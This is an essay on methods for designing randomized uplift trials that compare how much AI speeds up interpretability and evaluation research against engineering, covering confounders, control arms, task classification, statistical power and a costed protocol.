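Coding may also be the wrong step to focus on. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages about science, though message counts don't show where the scientists saved time. The scientists also followed up more often on requests that needed greater expertise, even within the same kind of task, which suggests that the same step may take more checking in some fields than in others.

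Measuring how long each step takes is laborious. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in intervals of about ten seconds, using 27 kinds of activity, and only 84 of those hours passed their quality checks. Step times can also mislead, because AI changes what people do. If coding takes a third of the time but the researcher then spends an hour reviewing the AI's code, coding looks three times as fast only because the review counts as a separate step. It is better to count the review as part of the coding.

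### Other causes of a false difference

Randomization makes each category's speedup a fair estimate for the people and tasks in that category, but the two categories may still differ in ways other than the kind of research. Those differences could produce a ratio of 1.5 between the speedups.

One possibility is that engineers are better at using AI. Suppose skilled users get a speedup of 2 and everyone else gets 1.25, in either field. If skilled users do 80% of the engineering tasks and 40% of the interpretability tasks, the measured speedups are 1.82 and 1.51, a ratio of 1.21. This ratio correctly compares how much AI helps the two fields with their current staff, but the difference would disappear if interpretability researchers learned to use AI as well as engineers do. Organisers can give everyone the same training and record each person's experience with AI before the trial. Adjusting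 for experience helps only if experience is a good measure of skill, and in METR's first trial, more experience had no clear benefit for developers.

Unequal dropout could have an effect of similar size. In the earlier example, abandoned tasks made a true speedup of 2 look like 1.6. If this happened only in interpretability, the trial would find a ratio of 1.25 when the true ratio was 1. If dropout affected both categories equally, the bias would largely cancel out. The organisers should therefore report how many tasks people abandoned in each arm of each category, since a total for the whole trial could hide these differences.

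A shared time limit biases the comparison against longer tasks. Suppose AI halves engineering tasks from 10 hours to 5 and interpretability tasks from 60 to 30, a speedup of 2 for both. With a 40-hour limit, the interpretability tasks without AI count as 40 hours, so their speedup appears to be 1.33, and the ratio of the engineering speedup to the interpretability speedup appears to be 1.5 instead of 1. Setting each limit as a multiple of the task's forecast length would avoid most of this bias.

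The rules for when a task counts as complete can also be stricter in one field than in the other. In the invented fine-tuning results, the same people had a speedup of 1.25 for reaching a run time of 40 minutes and 2 for reaching 25 minutes. A lenient rule for one field and a strict rule for the other could by itself produce a ratio of 1.6 between their speedups. The organisers could try to match the rules, for example by choosing thresholds that about 80% of people reach without AI in their allotted time. Measuring the speedup at two thresholds per task would show whether the ratio depends on the threshold.

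The choice of tasks would probably bias the ratio towards 1, because organisers will prefer interpretability tasks that are easy to score, and these tend to resemble engineering. Chan and colleagues expect results to depend on task selection, because well-defined work that splits into parallel pieces suits AI working alone, while long, ambiguous work favours collaboration with people.

METR (2026) similarly argues that an estimate that Anthropic's Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17% is probably too high. The estimate assumed that an 80% time saving on specific requests, such as translating a paragraph, applied to whole official categories of work. METR's objection is that people shift towards the tasks within a category that AI speeds up most. Likewise, a speedup on tasks labelled "interpretability" may not hold for the rest of the field. Organisers could reduce this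 bias by having researchers list their ordinary work first, drawing tasks from the list at random and only then working out how to score them. They should also report how many tasks they had to reject.

### Researchers who do both kinds of work

If the same people do both engineering and interpretability tasks, their general skill with AI affects both speedups and mostly cancels out of the ratio. If specialists in each field do the tasks, any difference in AI skill between the two groups stays in the ratio.

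Suppose a trial has 16 researchers, 290 tasks and a true ratio of 1.5. People's log speedups in each field have a standard deviation of 0.3, so about two thirds of people are within a factor of 1.35 of the typical speedup, and a person's log speedups in the two fields have a correlation of 0.5. For conclusions about researchers in general, the power is then about 70% if everyone does both kinds of work, but only 49% with eight specialists in each field. Even unlimited tasks would raise the power with specialists to only about 77%, because eight people give an imprecise estimate of a field's typical speedup.

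People who do both kinds of work are not ideal participants either, because there are fewer of them and many will be much better at one kind than the other. In METR's first trial, AI seemed to slow developers down less on unfamiliar tasks. An engineer with little experience in interpretability might therefore gain more from AI on interpretability work than an experienced interpretability researcher would, which would hide a larger speedup for engineering. People who are good at both may also choose interpretability projects that involve an unusual amount of code.

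The organisers should probably base the main comparison on researchers experienced in both fields and add some specialists as a check. If the specialists' ratio is very different, the organisers should examine experience and skill before attributing the gap to the work itself. With few specialists, though, only a large discrepancy would be informative.

### Sorting mixed tasks

Some tasks belong to both fields. A researcher who speeds up a script for recording a model's internal activity is doing engineering for the sake of interpretability. The organisers need a written rule for such cases, and the simplest is to go by what would complete the task:

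- If it ends when a system reaches a measured level of performance, it is engineering.
- If it ends with a tested explanation of a model's internal processes, it is interpretability.
- If it ends with a working test of a model's behaviour, it is evaluation.

By this rule, the faster script counts as engineering. A rule based on purpose would count it as interpretability, and the measured speedup for interpretability would probably be larger. Both rules are reasonable, but they define different estimands. The rule based on purpose is better for predicting how fast an interpretability team will work, because such teams have to write their own scripts.

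Two people who know both fields should sort the tasks independently, using descriptions written before randomization, and a third should settle disagreements. Sorting errors make the categories look more alike. If a fifth of the tasks in each category belong in the other one, a true ratio of 1.5 between the speedups shrinks to about 1.28, and the trial needs 2.8 times as many tasks to detect it.

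Some projects will remain hard to classify. The organisers can split a project into parts that researchers would naturally do separately, or create a third category for mixed work. They could also repeat the analysis without the disputed tasks. If a task turns into a different kind of work partway through, it should stay in its original category, because AI may have caused the change.

### Many categories and partial pooling

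With finer categories, organisers could find out which parts of interpretability or engineering AI helps most, but each category would have fewer tasks. Suppose 288 tasks are split equally into eight categories, and the noise is 0.62. Even if AI helped all eight equally, the highest measured speedup would typically be about 1.8 times the lowest. Eight categories also make 28 pairs, so an analyst who compared them all would expect one or two significant differences by chance.

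*Partial pooling* reduces this problem by moving each category's estimate towards the overall average, and moving it furthest where the data are weakest. On the log scale, the weight on a category's own result is:

weight = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across categories, and s is the standard error of the category's own estimate. In the example, s is 0.21, so if τ is 0.2, the weight is about 0.48. If the category's measured speedup is 1.1 and the trial average is 1.5, the pooled estimate is 1.29. With four times as many tasks in that category, the weight would rise to 0.79 and the estimate would be 1.17.

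Pooled estimates are usually closer to the truth on average, and Gelman notes that his factor of 16 doesn't generally apply to estimates of this sort. But pooling can hide a real difference in one category. If AI helps with seven kinds of engineering and does nothing for interpretability, pooling will pull the interpretability estimate towards the engineering average. With only a few categories, the data also provide little information about τ, so the result depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions. For the main comparison between engineering and interpretability, it is better to report the unpooled ratio and keep pooling for the smaller categories.

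### Fixing the comparisons in advance

Before the trial, the organisers should name one main comparison, such as the ratio of speedups between engineering and interpretability, and publish the sorting rule and the regression. Gelman (2018) warns against the usual practice of designing a study around the average effect and then searching for findings in the differences between groups, because those differences are much noisier than people realize.

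Becker and colleagues asked developers to rate their experience with each type of task from 1 to 5, and counted 4 and 5 as high because this made the groups roughly equal. That was reasonable in an exploratory analysis, but if a trial's main purpose is to compare groups, its organisers should choose the cutoff before seeing any completion times.

Adding a second main comparison, such as engineering with evaluation, raises the overall chance of a false positive. A simple way to keep that chance at 5% is to test each comparison at the 2.5% level, which requires about 21% more tasks per comparison. Alternatively, the organisers could rank the two comparisons and test the second only if the first is significant. This requires no extra tasks, but if the first is not significant, they cannot draw any formal conclusion about the second.

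The organisers should also decide in advance how close to 1 the ratio must be to treat the speedups as equal. Suppose they choose a range from 0.8 to 1.25. If a trial with 290 tasks finds a ratio of 1, the interval still runs from about 0.75 to 1.33, so a meaningful difference in either direction remains possible. With 970 tasks, the interval would run from 0.86 to 1.17, and they could reasonably conclude that AI speeds up both kinds of work by about the same factor.

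## Choosing the comparison group and running the trial

A trial with enough planned tasks can still fail if researchers refuse to work without AI, as some developers did when METR repeated its trial. The organisers therefore need a control arm that fits their question and that researchers will accept.

### Possible control arms

| Control arm | What the comparison estimates | Will researchers accept it? |
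|---|---|---|
| No AI | The whole speedup from AI | Many refuse, especially heavy users |
| An older model | What the newer model adds | Most probably will |
| A capped budget for AI use | What AI use beyond the cap adds | Probably, unless the cap is very low |
| AI barred from one step | What AI adds at that step | Probably, if they keep its help with coding |

Only the first comparison directly shows whether AI speeds up safety research as much as engineering. Giving the control arm an older model could reverse the answer. Suppose that, compared with unaided work, the older model speeds up engineering by a factor of 3 and interpretability by a factor of 1.2, and the newer model raises these factors to 4.5 and 2.4. The trial would find that interpretability gains more, because switching to the newer model speeds it up by a factor of 2 and engineering by only 1.5. Yet compared with unaided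 work, the newer model still speeds up engineering about 1.9 times as much as interpretability.

A capped budget has a different problem, because people spend the first dollars where AI helps most. Suppose a task takes 16 hours without AI, the first $10 of AI use saves six hours, and the next $90 saves one more. A trial with a $10 cap in the control arm would compare 10 hours with 9 and find a speedup of 1.11, although the full speedup over working without AI is 1.78. If interpretability researchers rarely spend more than $10, their two arms would be identical and the trial would find no speedup. This control arm suits a manager who is deciding how much to spend on AI.

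Barring the control arm from using AI for one step could help explain a difference between fields. For example, this group could use AI to write and run code but not to interpret results. The rule is hard to enforce because an assistant that plots a graph will often comment on what it shows, and the researcher can't easily disregard the comment after reading it.

Organisers could also avoid refusals by using old data. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests comparing the times of people who use the latest AI with recorded times from people who did the same tasks without it. According to the essay, the existing tasks are getting out of date and AI can do many of them alone. There are probably also few recorded times for interpretability work.

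A ban on AI is the best control arm for this trial if the organisers can keep each period without AI short and pay participants well for it. Going weeks without AI is a lot to ask, but two days at a time may not be. The organisers should first try to recruit a few people on these terms, and let the control group use an older model if most refuse.

### Timing people who run several agents

Suppose a researcher works on two tasks at once, switching between them while agents run, and finishes both after three hours. Each would have taken three hours without AI. If she times each task from start to finish, each takes three hours and AI seems to have saved no time. If she records only the minutes she spent on each task, they add up to three hours for work that would have taken six, a speedup of 2.

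Session logs can help divide the time. METR's published code for its transcript study calculates a "concurrency-adjusted human active time" and how many agents each person ran at once each day. Logs are probably more accurate than memory, but they miss the time a researcher spends thinking away from the keyboard.

The division should be manageable for most people. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that 84% of people using Claude Code ran at most two agents at a time over 30 days, though the data don't include agents from other companies. The other 16% are the hardest to time and may also gain the most from AI.

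Another solution is to time a whole bundle of tasks. In the example, the bundle would take six hours by hand and three with AI, and nobody would have to divide the three hours among the tasks. The organisers would then have to randomize bundles instead of tasks and include only one kind of research in each bundle. A simpler solution is to let people run as many agents as they like on one trial task at a time. This doesn't measure the gain from doing separate tasks in parallel, but a 16-hour task usually has enough parts to occupy several agents.

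### Waiting for computers

Interpretability and training experiments can take far longer to run than to prepare. Suppose AI cuts active human time from 10 hours to 5 on both an engineering task and an interpretability task. The engineering task also needs 2 hours of computing and the interpretability task needs 30, and the researcher can't continue either task while its computing runs.

| | Without AI | With AI | Speedup in active time | Speedup in elapsed time |
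|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 10 + 2 hours | 5 + 2 hours | 2 | 1.71 |
| Interpretability | 10 + 30 hours | 5 + 30 hours | 2 | 1.14 |

The ratio of speedups is 1 in active time and 1.5 in elapsed time. Active time is the better main endpoint for a trial about how much AI helps researchers, but the organisers should report both. They should also reserve machines for participants so that elapsed time doesn't depend on how busy a shared cluster is.

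AI can also save labour by using more computing power. Suppose a task takes a researcher 15 hours and 100 GPU-hours (hours of running time on one AI chip) without AI. With AI, she works for 10 hours but runs many more experiments and uses 400 GPU-hours. If her time costs $150 an hour and a GPU-hour costs $3, AI saves $750 in pay but adds $900 in computing costs.

Giving both arms the same computing limit prevents this and suits a team whose supply of chips is fixed. But it may understate the benefit at a rich company. Tadepalli expects companies to buy more computing power for experiments as AI speeds up their researchers. Whichever rule the organisers choose, they should record the GPU-hours used in each arm.

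### What practitioners report

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues contacted 53 people with experience of uplift studies and interviewed the 16 who agreed. The interviews covered 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants, and biology was the most common subject. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how companies run their own trials.

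An AI model may change during a study. One interviewee noticed "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" during preparations for a study. If the model changes for everyone at once, the arms remain comparable, but the trial estimates the effect of a changing system. A trial that compares fields also needs to account for task order, because if participants did their engineering tasks first and their interpretability tasks later, an update halfway through could look like a difference between the fields.

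The interviewees suggest having the developer agree to keep one version available throughout the trial. Even then, safeguards may affect one field more than another. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Fable 5's safeguards diverted some responses to the older Opus 4.8, and notes that Anthropic can retune them at any time. A researcher writing a test for dangerous capabilities may trigger safeguards more often than one speeding up a training script. The trial would then find a smaller speedup for evaluation work partly because those researchers were getting a weaker model. Organisers should log every diversion they can detect.

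**Shifting baselines.** Companies are building AI into search engines and editors, so the "without AI" condition includes more AI each year. One interviewee compared this to the boiling frog story, because each change is too gradual to notice. Paskov and colleagues recommend stating exactly which tools the control group can use and, for common settings, using the same set across studies.

Participants vary in their skill with AI. One interviewee expected a complete novice to gain little from AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. Practitioners handle this by screening for skill, training everyone, or randomizing separately within each experience level. Training changes the estimand to how much AI helps trained users.

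**Leakage between arms.** People in the control group may secretly use AI or pick up methods from colleagues who have it. Practitioners suggest lending out restricted laptops, blocking websites, scheduling the groups at different times and monitoring what people use. Some let participants admit at the end that they broke the rules, without losing pay or facing any other penalty.

Amnesty for control participants who admit to using AI is a good idea, but some practitioners use the admissions to decide whose data to exclude, which can undo the randomization. It is better to keep everyone in the main analysis and use the admissions to estimate how much this AI use diluted the effect. Bonuses for good results also give the control group a reason to use AI, which is an argument for hourly pay.

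### Reporting standards from medicine

Medical researchers use the CONSORT checklist, revised in 2025, to report randomized trials, and its companion, SPIRIT, to write the plan beforehand. An extension, CONSORT-AI, adds 14 items for trials of medical AI, such as the version of the algorithm tested. Kelly and colleagues argue that these standards need adapting because they were designed for medical settings and treatments that stay the same. Their own guidelines include publishing a completed CONSORT-AI or SPIRIT-AI checklist with each trial.

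The flow diagram, which counts participants at each stage from recruitment to analysis, is probably the most useful item for a productivity trial. The organisers should count tasks in the same way, separately for each arm and each kind of research. Readers could then see how many people declined to work without AI and how many interpretability tasks the organisers rejected as too hard to score.

Describing the treatment exactly is nearly as important, and a model's name is not enough. According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), users can run Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times its normal speed for double the price, so two trials of "Fable 5.2" could involve very different waiting times. Kelly and colleagues also recommend disclosing any support from the company whose product is being tested, including free access to its models.

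They also recommend that new claims about AI's effects meet a threshold of p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, because a young field can easily build on false positives. With 80% power, this would take about 70% more tasks, or roughly 490 instead of 290 to detect a ratio of 1.5. The concern is reasonable, but because models change so quickly, the money for the extra tasks would be better spent on a second trial with a newer model. Reporting the interval and the exact p-value would still let readers apply the stricter threshold.

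### A worked protocol

The following plan compares engineering with safety research, using 288 attempts at tasks that take an average of 16 active hours each.

1. **Recruitment.** The organisers recruit 36 researchers with experience in both fields, and tell them before they sign up that they will do half of the tasks without AI. They record how many people decline and ask what hourly rate would have changed their minds.
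2. **Training.** Everyone gets two paid days of practice, one with AI and one without. The unaided day matters because some participants may not have written code by hand for months. A short test measures their skill with AI.
3. **Task pool.** The organisers draw topics at random from lists of researchers' recent work and build 36 engineering, 18 interpretability and 18 evaluation tasks, each with a completion rule. They run AI agents on every task first to find faults in the rules, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggests. They keep tasks that an agent can solve alone, since these may be where AI saves the most time.
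4. **Assignment.** Each researcher gets four engineering, two interpretability and two evaluation tasks. A computer randomly chooses half of each kind for the AI arm, so that two people attempt each task with AI and two without. It also randomizes the order.
5. **Arms.** In the control arm, people use laptops that block generative AI but have the same editor and a search engine. In the AI arm, they use a fixed version of one leading model, with any number of agents. Both arms have a limit of 100 GPU-hours per task.
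6. **Grading.** Software checks each result against hidden material. Two graders who don't know the arm check for tricks and rate the quality.
7. **Analysis.** The main result is the ratio of the engineering speedup to the safety speedup, based on restricted mean times up to 32 active hours. Every attempt stays in its assigned arm.
8. **Stopping date.** The trial ends ten weeks after it starts, whatever the results. Until then, the organisers look only at data quality, such as dropout in each arm, and follow written rules for pausing the trial. If the developer withdraws the model early, the trial ends that day.

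Each person would work two days a week for eight weeks, or about 16 days in total, which leaves two weeks for delays. If the tasks are as noisy as those in METR's first trial, the plan has about an 80% chance of detecting a ratio of 1.5 between engineering and safety research. For interpretability alone, with 72 attempts, the chance is about 62%. These figures come from a regression on log times, so the organisers should use simulations to check them for restricted means.

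Reusing each task four times saves preparation but makes the result depend more on which tasks the organisers choose. If speedups vary between tasks as much as in the earlier example, the choice of tasks alone could easily produce a ratio of up to 1.2.

### The cost and how soon the result would date

At 16 hours a task and $150 an hour, 290 tasks cost about $0.7 million in pay and 970 cost about $2.3 million. Preparation and grading add a lot to this. Here is a rough budget for the protocol, in which the preparation time, grading time and chip price are guesses:

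| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the tasks | 288 attempts × 16 hours × $150 | $691,000 |
| Practice days | 36 people × 16 hours × $150 | $86,000 |
| Building the tasks | 72 tasks × 40 hours × $150 | $432,000 |
| Grading | 288 results × 2 graders × 0.5 hours × $150 | $43,000 |
| Computing | 288 attempts × 100 GPU-hours × $3 | $86,000 |
| Total | | $1,338,000 |

This estimate leaves out the organisers' salaries and the fees for using the model. The pay rate may also be too low. If experienced researchers wanted $500 an hour, their work on the tasks alone would cost $2.3 million.

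*We need to get serious about uplift studies* puts the cost much lower, at about $10,000 for each new model. That pays for one attempt at each of 50 one-hour tasks with AI, and the time without AI comes from existing estimates. Fifty attempts are too few to detect a moderate difference between two fields.

A shortage of skilled people, especially in operations, may be a bigger obstacle to running trials than cost, according to GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*. It recommends running trials about every six months, because long studies don't fit companies' release schedules.

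Even six months is long compared with the gaps between recent releases. Parrott and Shipper (2026) reviewed Fable 5.1 in *Vibe Check* on 1 September, and Mowshowitz reviewed Fable 5.2 eleven weeks later. When METR published its pilot with Fable 5 on 30 November, two newer versions were already out. Trials of policies and services can take far longer. The Center for Global Development warns that a randomized trial can last two years or more, by which time the model may no longer be available.

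New models are released quickly, which favours the smaller trial. With the larger trial's 970 tasks, the organisers could detect a ratio of 1.25, but one new model might change the ratio by more than that. The larger trial would also need about 120 researchers with experience in both fields, and there may not be that many, or they may not be willing to take part.

Measurements of how long tasks take without AI should stay useful for longer than measurements of how much AI speeds them up. METR makes a similar point about the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. That trial established how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about, and so gave later trials a baseline.

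In the same way, new participants could attempt the 72 tasks with a later model, and the organisers could compare their times with the stored ones. Pay for 144 attempts would be at most about $350,000. This comparison would not be randomized, and the tasks would have to stay secret. Each time, a few new attempts without AI would show whether the old baseline still held.
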